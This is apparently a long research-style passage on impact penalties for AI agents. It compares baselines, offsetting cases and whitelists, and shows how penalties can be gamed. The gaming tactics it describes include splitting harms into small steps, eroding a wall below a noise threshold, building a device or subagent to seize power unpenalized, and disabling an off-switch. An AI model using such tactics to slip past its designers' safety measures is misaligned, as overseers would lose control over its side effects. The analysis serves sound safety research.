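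Vika (2020) shows this in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* with a car and a red light. (Vika is Krakovna's username on the forum LessWrong.) The agent drives along a straight road from A and earns a reward for reaching B. It has to accelerate to start, but then the car keeps a constant speed by itself, so the null action carries it along the road. Further on, the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent does nothing there, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. To prevent this, the agent has to brake and then accelerate again.

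Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent earns 50 for reaching B and loses 1 for being late if it stops at the light. It is penalized 30 for a difference in whether the pedestrian survives, but not for a difference in the car's position.

| Agent's action | Forecast after this action | Forecast after the null action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates away from A | the car rolls on and hits the pedestrian | the car stays parked and the pedestrian is safe | 30 |
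| Rolls on at the light | the car hits the pedestrian | the car hits the pedestrian | 0 |
| Brakes at the light | the pedestrian is safe | the car hits the pedestrian | 30, or 0 if only losses count |
| Accelerates again once the road is clear | the car reaches B | the car stays at the light | 0 |

The agent incurs the first penalty of 30 as soon as it sets off. The inaction rollout simulates what happens if the agent never touches the controls again, so a plan to brake doesn't change the forecast. A careful driver therefore receives the same penalty of 30 as a reckless one, and stopping later doesn't reduce it.

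By the time the car reaches the light, it will hit the pedestrian unless the agent acts. Rolling on is the null action, so the stepwise penalty for it is zero. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives the fact that not acting incurs zero penalty as a reason for choosing the stepwise baseline.

Braking changes the default outcome. If the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, saving the pedestrian counts as a deviation and adds another 30 to the agent's penalty. If the measure counts only losses, braking adds no penalty, but the agent still loses 1 for arriving late. The next table gives the totals and includes the initial inaction baseline for comparison. In that baseline, the car never leaves A and the pedestrian is always safe.

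| Baseline | Run the light | Stop at the light | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, all changes count | 20 | −11 | 0 |
| Stepwise, only losses count | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| Initial inaction | 20 | 49 | 0 |

Raising the weight β does not help. If the penalty for the pedestrian is *p* instead of 30, running the light under the stepwise baseline is worth 50 − *p*. Stopping is always worse, at 49 − *p* if only losses count and 49 − 2*p* if all changes do. The agent stays parked when *p* is above 50 and runs the light when *p* is below 50, so a designer who lowers β step by step will never find a setting at which the agent stops for the pedestrian. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent stops whenever *p* is above 1.

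An agent that could predict far enough ahead might avoid this problem by waiting at A until the crossing was clear. Waiting incurs no penalty, and once the crossing was clear, the forecast for setting off would contain no collision. But this works only if there is a moment when the car could leave A and roll to B without hitting anyone, and on a road with dozens of crossings there may be none.

### The open door

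The agent goes wrong at the light because it has no reason to undo what it did earlier. Krakovna and colleagues give a household example in their 2020 paper. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so leaving it open adds no further penalty.

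As with the rescued vase on the conveyor belt, the agent would lose something by undoing the change and would avoid no penalty. That incentive to leave the change in place was welcome with the vase, but here it stops the agent from closing a door.

An agent is offsetting when it closes a door it opened, or brakes after accelerating. Krakovna argues that whether offsetting is good depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Rescuing the vase is part of the task, so the agent should not undo it. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should, if it can, prevent unwanted effects such as the draught or strangers who might walk in.

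The same physical act can be either kind of offsetting, depending on what the designers wanted. If the task had been to air the house, an agent that opened the door, collected its reward and shut the door again would be undoing its own work, even though the house, the door and the wind would be the same as before. Neither inaction baseline includes information about what the designers wanted.

The designer therefore faces a trade-off. The feature of the stepwise baseline that removes the agent's reason to smash the vase also means that the agent gets no credit for preventing a delayed effect it has set in motion. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to smash the vase. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off, as Krakovna notes, but it led agents to take away a person's sushi. She proposes returning to the initial inaction baseline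 and having the task reward protect the results that people want to keep.

The case against the stepwise baseline rests on argument so far. Krakovna and colleagues ran gridworld experiments in the same paper, but they did not test the door or red light examples. The argument needs little experimental support because it follows from the definition of the penalty. Experiments could still show how often the problem arises in tasks that people would actually give an agent.

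Lindner and colleagues accept the distinction between the two kinds of offsetting and conclude that the field needs a new baseline that permits the useful kind and prevents the harmful kind. For a task with a clear goal state, they suggest that the designer could use a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to find everything the goal state directly causes. The agent would have to leave those effects alone but could undo anything else. Getting the vase off the belt causes it to survive, so the agent may not reverse that effect, but arriving at the shop does not cause the vase at home to break, so the agent may close the door.

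The sketch requires a causal graph of the agent's surroundings, which is hard to obtain outside a gridworld. Lindner and colleagues also leave open how to extend it to tasks where the agent earns reward gradually and there is no single goal state. Like the exemption for downstream consequences, the sketch protects everything that success causes, including the spread of Yudkowsky's pink nanomachines.

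Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same steps. Within this window, the comparison works like the initial inaction baseline, so an agent whose window covers both the start of the drive and the crossing would have a reason to brake. The penalty does not cover effects that appear after the window. Naiff and Goel think this may be a desirable middle ground because they worry little about short-term offsetting.

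However, the length of the window doesn't track the distinction that matters. An agent can lift a vase off a belt and put it back in a few steps, while a car may drive a mile before it reaches a red light. A window long enough to cover the red light would therefore bring back the problem of the smashed vase.

### Does the measure need to know what a pedestrian is?

In the comments on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong thought the red light instead illustrated a need for more "semantic structure", meaning that the measure should reflect what things are and what they mean to people. It is bad if the car kills a pedestrian, but fine if it makes a pigeon on the road fly away.

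Krakovna disagreed about this example. She wants the baseline to give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, whether it concerns a pedestrian or a pigeon, and the deviation measure to determine how much each effect matters. She thought relative reachability and attainable utility would distinguish the two cases because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than startling the pigeon.

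The arithmetic above supports her on the narrow point. An agent that understood how much a human life matters would use a larger *p*, perhaps 3,000 instead of 30, and would refuse to drive at all. That is safer than running people over, but no value of *p* would make it drive and stop at the light. A better grasp of human concepts cannot fix this, because the comparison treats the collision as the default.

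Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar measures, gave the example of an agent that must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular ideas about how these compare, and he asked whether Krakovna believed a designer could capture them all by tuning a few constants in a formula for lost options.

She replied that she would like to use as little semantic structure as possible but that impact measures probably need some. An agent might learn this without explicit instruction, for instance by observing how people have arranged the world, and the measure could then give more weight to states in which the cats are alive. Holtman answered that such a setup relies on more human input than it appears to, because even a single button that the owner presses to show dislike draws on everything the owner knows about what matters.

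Alex Turner thought the answer depended on what the measure is for. He cared most about stopping a very capable agent from seizing power, and he expected that a clean solution, if one exists, would need no semantic structure. He thought avoiding ordinary side effects would eventually need some, partly because people value a cat and a pigeon differently, and partly because some harms are too far away to affect the agent's options. If an agent's action breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, the agent can still do everything it could before, so its attainable utility hardly changes.

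A count of the agent's options can also miss harms for reasons other than distance. A stranger's death may close off very few of a delivery car's future options. Krakovna's comparison between the pedestrian and the pigeon is plausible as a ranking, but a measure can rank the two correctly and still penalize the pedestrian's death far too little.

### The winding road

At the red light, doing nothing is harmful only for a moment, but on a winding road, a driver who takes the null action at any point crashes. Krakovna and colleagues raised this case in the relative reachability paper. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the coffee would also have ended up on the floor in the crash.

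The penalty also leaves out any other damage that the crash would have done, such as a cracked windscreen or a passenger's broken arm. It still counts harms that the crash would have prevented. If the agent steers around the bend and hits a cyclist whom the crashing car would never have reached, the penalty counts the cyclist's injuries in full.

If the measure counts all changes, it also penalizes steering. Each turn of the wheel prevents the crash that would have happened by default, and the penalty treats the missing crash as the agent's impact. Suppose the road has ten bends, a crash counts for 40 and spilled coffee for 2. A driver who keeps the coffee in the cup differs from the baseline by 42 at every bend, for a total penalty of 420. If the driver spills it at the first bend, the difference is only 40 each time and the total falls to 400. The agent can therefore lower its penalty by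 spilling the coffee, and lower it further by never leaving home.

Counting only losses removes the penalty for steering, but the agent can still spill the coffee without penalty. It also removes the penalty on gains, which Turner and colleagues needed to keep their agent from disabling its off-switch.

Naiff and Goel extend the problem to any task that takes a sequence of actions and does harm if the agent suddenly stops. Examples include a robot surgeon halfway through an operation and a person carrying a full pan of hot oil across a kitchen. Inaction rollouts make such tasks look worse than they are. Lindner and colleagues note that under such a rollout, an agent can jump but cannot plan for its landing.

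The initial inaction baseline does better if the car begins the episode in a garage, because the comparison world then contains a parked car and a full cup. It doesn't help if the agent takes the wheel from a person while the car is moving, because, as Lindner and colleagues note, doing nothing from the start is then unsafe too.

### A better default than doing nothing

The obvious fix is to compare the agent's action with a more sensible default than the null action. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. A car that follows the road doesn't crash, so the agent would be penalized for spilling the coffee but not for steering. They add that such a default is hard to define independently of the task. Following the road isn't a useful default for surgery or cooking. The designers would need a separate default for each job, and to write it they would have to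 know a good deal about how to do the job safely. The penalty was supposed to spare them much of that work.

Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should represent a safe policy, in which the agent harms neither its environment nor itself. Experts could design one for a given task, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Lindner and colleagues say that finding a safe baseline for any task that requires continuous control is an open problem, which researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties there.

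Krakovna, by contrast, sees the baseline as only a description of what happens by default. Adam Shimi, another commenter on her post, had asked whether an impact measure should also judge the baseline, since in some examples it describes what should happen and in others, such as the pedestrian's death, what should not. She replied that the baseline serves to filter out effects the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. If designers never deploy an agent and somebody dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each new environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

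Her answer works for the initial inaction baseline, where the default is a world without the agent's actions, but not for the stepwise baseline. The car is rolling towards the pedestrian because the agent accelerated, so a filter that removes the collision at the light removes an effect that the agent caused. Under a stepwise baseline, the agent's earlier choices help determine the default, so somebody has to make sure that the default is acceptable at every step.

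Shimi suggested comparing the possible next states with the current one instead. The pedestrian is alive now, so hitting them would be a bigger change than braking, though he granted that the door case was less clear. Turner said he kept returning to this idea, but that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is running now and could stay running would treat being switched off as a very large change.

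Another option is to keep the null action in the baseline and change only the forecast of what follows the agent's own action. Lindner and colleagues propose basing that forecast on the agent's current policy, so that a driver who intends to brake would not be penalized for a collision when setting off. That corrects the penalty for accelerating in the red-light example. At the light, though, rolling on still incurs no penalty and stopping still makes the agent late, so an agent that decides afresh at each step will run the light whatever it intended at A, and an accurate forecast would have predicted this.

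Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction at each step. This policy would capture what normally happens, and the agent would then improve on it. If the policy drives like an ordinary, careful person, the forecast for setting off in the red-light example no longer contains a collision, because the ordinary driver would brake. At the light, braking is the default, so the agent loses only the 1 for arriving late, while rolling on carries the penalty of 30. Stopping is then worth 49 and running the light 20. If ordinary people close the front door when they go out, the same method deals with the door.

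The improvement comes entirely from what the default policy has learned about ordinary conduct. There are plenty of examples of ordinary driving, but none of a task that nobody has done before. The null action is also no longer automatically exempt from the penalty. The agent can now do whatever the default policy would have done without penalty, including its bad habits. If the policy learned from drivers who pass cyclists too closely, the agent can do the same without being penalized.

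## How can steps that are each permitted add up to a large harm?

At the red light, the stepwise penalty missed a large harm because the harm had already become the default. A penalty can also score every step correctly and still allow a large change, if the agent makes the change in pieces that are each small or ordinary enough to pass. Whether this works depends on the rule that scores the pieces and on whether the agent is also penalized for the total. The gridworld experiments didn't test this, so the support for it is mostly argument and arithmetic.

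### Chains of allowed changes

In a 2018 post on his website TurnTrout, Alex Turner proposed penalizing an agent for every change that isn't on a whitelist of allowed changes. The agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one is, such as 50% chair, 30% phone and 20% computer. When an action shifts these probabilities, the agent is penalized in proportion to the shift, unless the shift matches an allowed change. Designers can show the agent videos of acceptable changes instead of writing the list by hand. If no video shows a vase turning into shards, the agent avoids breaking vases.

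Turner tested the whitelist in 100 random gridworlds of up to 5×5 squares, where the agent earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. With a reasonable amount of sensor noise, the agent with the whitelist broke nothing and finished every level. The test counted broken objects and failed levels, so it doesn't show what the agent would do with a chain of permitted changes.

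Permission on the whitelist to turn A into B doesn't include permission to turn B back into A. But permissions can combine, because the agent compares its beliefs at one moment with its beliefs at the next. If the list allows A to become B and B to become C, the agent can turn A into C in two steps without any single comparison showing a change from A to C. Turner presents this as a feature of the method and calls the whitelist "provably closed under transitivity".

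Suppose one training video shows a librarian cutting a book into loose pages to scan it, and another shows somebody recycling loose pages into pulp. The whitelist would then allow books to become loose pages and loose pages to become pulp, so the agent could pulp the library's books without penalty, even though no video showed anybody pulping a book.

In the comments on the post *Worrying about the Vase*, one reader pointed out that chains aren't always practical. The agent must be able to change A to B and then B to C, and this may be much harder than going straight from A to C. Cutting up a library page by page takes far longer than tipping the shelves into a pulping machine. Turner agreed that the detour might take extra time or resources, but said his claim was about what people ought to prefer. He argued that anyone who accepts both changes should not reject A becoming C over time.

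The library is a counterexample to that principle, at least for a list as coarse as this one. People accept the loose pages of a scanned book because someone will bind them again, and they accept pulping loose pages because the pages in the recycling video were old newspapers. The label "loose pages" covers both, so once the book is in pieces, the agent's description of the world no longer includes the fact that made pulping wrong, which is that the pages belong to a book. A finer list with a separate label for pages from a book would prevent this sequence of steps, but the designer would have to notice the sequence before knowing to add the label.

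The reader suggested working out in advance every change that the chains allow, which is easy for a finite list. The resulting list could be long. If nine allowed changes link ten kinds of object in a row, they permit 45 changes in total, including 36 that nobody listed. To block one of those 36, the designer has to remove a link or split a label, and removing a link also forbids something useful, such as scanning.

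A learned list raises a further difficulty because the agent has to generalize from its examples. The same reader imagined an agent that has seen people repaint a few tiles and should conclude that it may paint any tile any colour. He asked how it could do so without also concluding, after seeing a traffic light change from red to green, that it may change the light from green to red. A single wrong conclusion can permit many more changes. If there are two separate rows of five kinds of object, and each kind may change into any later kind in its row, 20 changes are permitted. Mistakenly linking the end of one row to the start of the other raises that to 45.

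Turner also described a version without fixed labels, in which a neural network places every object at a point in an abstract space, with similar objects close together. The penalty for a change is its distance from the nearest allowed change, measured as the distance between their starting points plus the distance between their end points. He conceded that chains are harder to work out in this version. If the space is a line and the allowed changes run from 0 to 1 and from 1.1 to 2, going directly from 0 to 2 has a penalty of 1. Going through 1 has no penalty for the first step and a penalty of 0.1 for the second, so the total is a tenth of the direct penalty. A designer would therefore have to look for allowed changes that nearly meet, as well as those that do.

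Another method, suggested in the comments, lists the features of the world that the agent may change and lets it ask people about a few others. A chain of permitted steps can't produce the same surprise with this method, because permission to change a feature already covers every possible change to it. But the designer approves much more at once. For example, permission to alter books includes permission to pulp them.

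An agent could also split an object instead of a process. Turner describes a whitelist that doesn't allow the agent to break a floor into tiles. If the agent later comes to see the floor as a collection of tiles, it may no longer consider removing tiles a side effect. It could then remove the whole floor one tile at a time without changing anything it classifies as a floor.

### A limit on each step

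Suppose designers forbid any step with a deviation above 0.1 and ignore smaller deviations. An agent can then take ten permitted steps of 0.09 each and reach a total deviation of 0.9, nine times the limit for a single step.

Turner's whitelist accidentally contains a limit of this kind. Because sensors are noisy, he reduces the penalty for a shift in the agent's beliefs when the shift is likely to be noise. He points out that an agent could avoid the penalty by making forbidden changes slowly. For example, a camera's confidence that it sees a wall might vary by two percentage points from one moment to the next. If the agent hits the wall with a hammer and the confidence drops by 75 points, the drop is clearly not noise, and the agent is penalized. If the agent sands the wall away so slowly that the confidence drops by only one point per step, every drop looks like noise.

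He thinks the problem would disappear for an advanced agent whose beliefs are accurate enough to need no such correction. A less advanced agent could compare its current reading with one from 75 steps ago. Camera noise stays at about two points over any interval, so a drop of 75 points would stand out. But someone has to choose how far back to look, and a slow enough change would still go undetected.

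A limit on total impact prevents small permitted steps from adding up to a large harm. Another post on TurnTrout describes two ways to apply a single allowance *R* to a whole plan. *R* can be a search radius, which is the largest impact a plan may have. It can also be an exchange rate, where the agent maximizes utility(plan) − impact(plan)/*R*, so *R* determines how much utility the agent gives up per unit of impact. Either way, ten steps with an impact of 0.09 each count as 0.9.

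*Towards a New Impact Measure* builds a budget into the attainable utility penalty. Turner defines one unit of impact as the penalty for switching on an imagined device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The designers allow the agent *N* units. The agent adds up the penalties for each step in a plan and divides the sum by *N* units. Since the task is worth at most 1, a plan that exceeds the budget is always worse than doing nothing. With a budget of ten units and steps of 1.2 units each, an agent could take eight steps, for a total of 9.6, but not a ninth.

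The budget works only if the agent keeps counting the penalties from its earlier actions. On TurnTrout, Turner gives the example of a button with an expected gain of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1 for each press. No single plan would include more than five presses, because the penalties would then exceed the gain. But if the agent presses the button, gets nothing, and makes a new plan that ignores the old penalty, the next press again appears to offer a gain of 0.5 for a penalty of 0.1. An unlucky agent could keep pressing, with each decision looking reasonable by itself, until it revised its estimate of the button.

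Turner's fix subtracts all past penalties from any plan that includes an action, but leaves the value of doing nothing unchanged. After four unlucky presses, a fifth press is worth 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, so the agent has no reason to press again. Under this rule, the agent can use up its budget and then stop, even in the middle of a job.

Past penalties reset at the end of each epoch, a long period for which Turner suggests 100 years. The agent doesn't plan beyond the current epoch, so it has no reason to spread a scheme over two epochs. With short epochs, however, the budget becomes another per-step limit. A household robot that used 90% of its budget each day, with a reset every morning, would use about 328 budgets in a year. Many agents running side by side, each with its own budget, would also use many budgets in total.

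People can also raise the budget in small steps. Turner would start with a low *N* and increase it slowly until the agent becomes useful. He reports the researcher Abram Demski's objection that this invites abuse by greedy human reasoning. People don't know which new plans the next unit will allow until they try it, and one more unit always looks small compared with those the agent already has. Turner accepts the point but sees no reliable way to find the lowest useful budget automatically without bringing in human values.

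### How the penalty grows with the size of a step

Even when the agent is penalized for every step, the total penalty may depend on how it divides the work. One possible measure in *Low impact* adds up how far each atom ends up from where the null action would have left it. Suppose we apply this measure to a single crate, using the stepwise baseline. Moving the crate ten metres gives a total penalty of 10, whether the agent does it in one step or in ten steps of one metre each. If a designer squares each distance before adding, the single move gives a penalty of 100, while the ten short moves give a total of 10.

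The next table applies several rules to a total deviation of 0.9, which the agent can divide into equal steps. The numbers are illustrations.

| Rule for each step | One step of 0.9 | Ten steps of 0.09 | A hundred steps of 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation itself (plain sum) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Square of the deviation | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.0081 |
| Only the part above 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root of the deviation | 0.95 | 3 | 9.5 |

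In general, if the agent divides a deviation *D* into *n* equal steps and the rule raises each step to the power *p*, the total is

*n* · (*D*/*n*)ᵖ = *D*ᵖ / *n*ᵖ⁻¹

When *p* is 2, doubling the number of steps halves the penalty, which gives the agent a reason to make large changes gradually. A designer might well choose a square anyway, because it penalizes trivial changes very little and large ones heavily, which is roughly what people want from a cautious agent.

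Raising the weight β doesn't fix this, because an agent that can divide its work finely enough will get past any fixed weight. If the task is worth 0.5, β has to exceed 0.5/0.081, or about 6.2, to deter the agent from doing the harm in ten steps, and 62 to deter it from doing the harm in a hundred. At a weight of 62, a single ordinary step with a deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.62, so the agent would refuse a harmless job to avoid it.

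An agent that values early reward has some reason not to spread a harm over many small steps, because going slowly delays the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, finishing nine steps later lowers the reward's value by about 9%, which is small compared with a tenfold cut in the penalty. Some harms, such as breaking a vase, also can't be divided into smaller steps.

The square root creates the opposite problem. Suppose ten vases stand in the agent's way, and moving one aside is a deviation of 0.01. The penalty for moving all ten separately is 10 × √0.01 = 1. If sweeping them off the table in one movement is a deviation of 0.9, the penalty is √0.9 ≈ 0.95, so the agent breaks them. Of these powers, only *p* = 1 gives the agent no reason to split its work or lump it together.

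### Why a plain sum resists splitting

The penalty in *Towards a New Impact Measure* is a plain sum of absolute changes, and Turner argues that dividing a plan into finer steps can only make it larger. His example is a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. For the first step, the agent compares opening the door and then waiting against waiting the whole time. For the second, it compares opening the door, walking across the room and then waiting against only opening the door and then waiting. The forecast for each step becomes the baseline for the next.

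Let *V*₀ be what the agent could achieve for some other reward after waiting throughout, *V*₁ what it could achieve after opening the door and waiting, and so on up to *V*ₙ for the finished plan. Then

|*V*₁ − *V*₀| + |*V*₂ − *V*₁| + … + |*V*ₙ − *V*ₙ₋₁| ≥ |*V*ₙ − *V*₀|

The triangle inequality guarantees that the agent's total penalty is at least the difference between the finished plan and doing nothing, however many steps it uses. If the four values are 100, 97, 95 and 90, the total penalty is 3 + 2 + 5 = 10, which equals the difference between the first value and the last.

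Penalizing each step can produce a larger total than penalizing only the net change. If the values are 100, 104, 95 and 90, the step penalties total 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, although the net change is only 10, because the agent is penalized for the temporary gain and again for losing it. A harmless plan can therefore receive a large penalty if it passes through a state that looks dangerous. Turner lists this among his open questions, along with the suggestion that the penalty should not depend on the size of the steps.

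The argument requires the penalty for every step to be measured on the same scale. Turner and colleagues' 2019 formula divides each change by what the agent could attain by doing nothing, and in a 2020 post on TurnTrout, Turner notes that this makes the penalty smaller as the agent becomes more powerful. Suppose an agent increases its ability from 1 to 10, and its ability stays the same whenever it does nothing. If it does this in one step, the penalty is (10 − 1)/1 = 9. If it takes ten steps that each increase its ability by about 26%, the penalty is about 0.26 per step, or 2.6 in all, which is less than a third as large.

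The paperclip unit avoids this because Turner would use the smallest nonzero value that the agent has ever calculated for it. The unit can therefore never grow, so dividing by it can only increase the penalty for a given change over time.

Relative reachability has a different problem, because its penalty barely grows after the first few broken vases. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can't lower its total penalty by breaking a hundred vases one at a time instead of all together. But once it has broken ten, breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001 to the total. Almost every step carries a tiny penalty, although a person would see each vase as an equal loss.

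### Dangerous states that are already within reach

Relative reachability counts an option whether or not the agent uses it. If the agent can already reach a dangerous state, the baseline includes that state as an option, so going there changes the comparison very little.

Suppose a maintenance robot stands ten steps from the control room of a dam. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the control room's reachability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Each step towards the room adds about 0.01, and reachability is 1 on arrival, so the whole walk adds only about 0.096. This is an illustration, not a published result, but it follows directly from the definition.

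If the measure counts only losses of reachability, the robot gets no penalty for moving closer to the control room. It may get a small penalty for moving away from other places, at most 0.096 for each state if it can walk back in ten steps. If the measure counts all changes, the control room adds 0.096 to the penalty before averaging, or about 0.0001 after averaging over 1,000 states. Without discounting, the control room's reachability was 1 from the start, so getting there adds nothing under either rule.

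The next table gives the total rise in reachability, before averaging, when an agent goes all the way to a state. The last column uses the discount from Turner and colleagues' gridworlds.

| Distance to the state | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.65 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

A patient agent can already reach nearly everything, so moving closer to anything adds very little to its penalty. A robot that could jump straight into the control room would add the same 0.096 to its penalty as one that got there in small steps, so dividing the journey isn't what keeps the penalty low here.

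These measures still penalize a step that closes off many other states. If the robot opens the sluice gates and floods the valley, making the 40% of all states that have dry houses in them unreachable, the penalty is 0.4, however small the penalty for walking to the control room was. Flooding the valley in ten stages doesn't reduce the total, because the ten losses still come to 0.4 when simply added together. The gap therefore concerns states from which the agent could get back to where it was.

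A state can be harmful even if the agent keeps almost all of its options. For example, an agent that copies 10,000 patients' medical records violates their privacy but loses almost no options, because it can delete the copies whenever it likes. Turner's 2018 measure uses the agent's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability to achieve theirs, but in this case the patients' ability can fall while the agent's barely changes.

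Attainable utility has the same weakness when it is measured only one step ahead, as in the off-switch task. Turner argues more generally in his 2020 post that if the designers are going to shut the agent down in five minutes, the agent incurs almost no penalty for preventing it.

He proposed scaling the penalty differently. The new version uses only the agent's own task reward and penalizes only increases in how much of it the agent could earn later. It divides each increase by what the agent would lose by wasting one step. If the control room is the robot's goal, a step towards it might raise the robot's future reward by 1%. Wasting the step would lose about 1%, so the ratio is roughly 1 and the robot receives the full penalty weight λ. Ten such steps add up to a penalty of about 10λ, even though each changes very little in absolute terms.

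Turner tested this in the off-switch gridworld. The agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1 with the old formula, but only at values up to 0.125 with the new one.

The new scaling also has weaknesses. The penalty for one step is generally no more than λ, however much ability the agent gains from it, so one enormous step is penalised less than ten modest ones. Efficient work towards a harmless goal is also heavily penalised, since every well-chosen step can incur a penalty of about λ. And because the formula depends only on the agent's own reward, it doesn't penalise breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the task. Turner left open whether the formula would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in richer environments.

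An agent might even reduce the penalty for each step to zero. A commenter on Turner's 2018 post imagined an agent that can seize control in 100 steps. Before it starts, it builds a device that will delay it by one step if it never pauses on the way. If the agent works without a break, the device delays it and it has control after 101 steps. If it pauses once, the device does nothing, but the pause itself means the agent still has control after 101 steps. A one-step comparison between working and pausing therefore shows no difference at any of the 100 steps, and the agent loses only one step. Stuart Armstrong later described a version in which the agent spends those steps building a second agent.

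An inaction rollout would weaken this trick because both forecasts would contain pauses. The device would stay idle in both, so working would again bring control one step closer than pausing. For the trick to work, the agent would also have to build the device without incurring much of a penalty.

### Would intent verification catch it?

Turner hoped that intent verification, his check that every action serves the task better than doing nothing, would stop several ways of gaming the penalty. One is to delay an impact until the epoch has ended. Another is to build a machine that detects which reward the agent is pursuing and shows the agent whatever observations keep its attainable utilities unchanged. He thought if the actions are small enough, every such scheme includes at least one action that doesn't help with the task.

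The check should probably block the delaying device, because building it only slows the agent down. But ordinary splitting contains no useless step to block. Suppose a robot has to reach a pipe under a tiled floor. Each tile it removes brings it nearer to the pipe, so the check permits every removal. Likewise, an agent with an order for paper pulp makes progress both when it cuts up a book and when it pulps the pages.

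The check doesn't stop deliberate splitting either. Under a squared penalty, an agent might do in a hundred small steps what it could have done in one. Each step is still better for the task than doing nothing, which is the only alternative the check compares it with. To catch the agent, designers would have to compare its plan with the faster one it would have followed without a penalty. Turner's stricter variant does this by following the plan of an agent with no impact penalty. It would remove the reason to go slowly, but it would still need a sound way to add up the impact to know when to stop.

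How much this matters depends on whether an agent searches for such plans. Turner has since added a note to these posts saying that they treat rewards as specifying goals, which he now considers a misconception. He now thinks a reward works more like a learning rate that shapes the system during training. An agent trained with a squared penalty might never discover that it could divide a harm into a hundred parts, but one that explicitly searches for the highest-scoring plan, as the planning agents in the gridworlds did, is much more likely to discover this.

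Intent verification works best when actions are very small, but under a squared penalty or a per-step limit, small actions also let an agent split up a large change to reduce the penalty or stay under the limit. This conflict doesn't arise when the penalty is a plain sum on a fixed scale, because splitting a change into smaller actions never lowers its total penalty.

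## Can the agent avoid a stepwise penalty by acting through others?

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent receives no penalty for taking the null action. This keeps a rescued vase safe, but it also lets an agent avoid further penalties by getting somebody or something else to do its work. The agent could build a second AI system, give it the task and then take the null action for ever. Alignment researchers call such a helper a subagent.

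Stuart Armstrong gives a short proof of the problem in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. In a deterministic world, an agent that takes the null action ends up in the baseline state itself, so

*s*ₜ = *s*′ₜ and *d*(*s*ₜ ; *s*′ₜ) = 0

The helper may have flooded a valley during that step, but it floods the valley in the comparison world too. The proof works for any deviation measure that gives 0 when two states are identical. The helper can take any action, as long as the agent can still take the null action.

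In a random world, the two states may differ even when the agent does nothing. Armstrong notes that the penalty then partly measures impact and partly measures how random the world is. Suppose a person knocks over a vase 10% of the time, and the penalty compares what happened with a separate draw of the same chance. The two outcomes differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so an idle agent incurs a small penalty on average. This penalty does little to restrain the helper. If anything, the agent would want the helper to lock the person out, because the vase would then be intact in both draws.

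### The buttons and the teleporters

The agent could still incur a penalty while it builds the helper. In the blog post *Appendix* (2020), Armstrong describes a gridworld where the agent avoids that penalty. A robot is in a very long corridor and earns a reward by standing on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers use an attainable utility penalty with one other reward, for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting.

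The red-button reward the robot could attain depends on its distance from the nearest glowing square. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the red button is worth 100, the blue button is worth 1, and each step counts 99% as much as the one before. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square and would need three steps to reach the red button, so it could attain 100 × 0.99³ = 97.0. It could attain 98.0 from one move away and 96.1 from three. Any step that changes this distance carries a penalty of about 1, as much as the blue button is worth, so the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from a glowing square.

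Now suppose the robot can assemble a helper from materials lying next to it. It stays two moves from a glowing square throughout, so its attainable utility doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. The helper then walks to the glowing square and teleports to the blue button while the robot stands still. If the zigzag walk takes 200 steps and building the helper takes 20, the plans compare as follows (without discounting the penalties):

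| Plan | Steps to the blue button | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot teleports there itself | 3 | 0.97 | 1.97 | −1.00 |
| The robot zigzags down the corridor | 200 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| The robot builds a helper and stands still | 23 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |

The penalty keeps the robot itself from learning to teleport, but the robot's best plan is now to create another robot that can.

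A reader asked how the robot gets the reward when the helper is on the button. Armstrong replied that the reward might count any robot on the button, and that if the first robot had to be there in person, the helper could cripple it and carry it there. Turner wrote in the comments that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power. He called this the main remaining challenge in impact measurement.

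### What inaction rollouts catch

Krakovna replied that the stepwise baseline should be judged with inaction rollouts, because without them it misses every delayed effect, with or without a helper. With rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty on the step when it creates the helper, for whatever the helper is forecast to do. She thought the robot in the corridor escaped this penalty because the red-button reward counted only the robot itself and the helper never went to the red button. If the reward had counted any robot and the helper had pressed the button, the forecast would have included the press.

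An agent could therefore avoid the penalty only by using helpers that earn none of the other rewards, and designers could choose rewards that any helper would earn. Krakovna suggested a reward for reaching any state except the one before the helper existed. If nothing else in the world moves, the world is forecast to stay in that state without a helper, but to leave it at least once with one.

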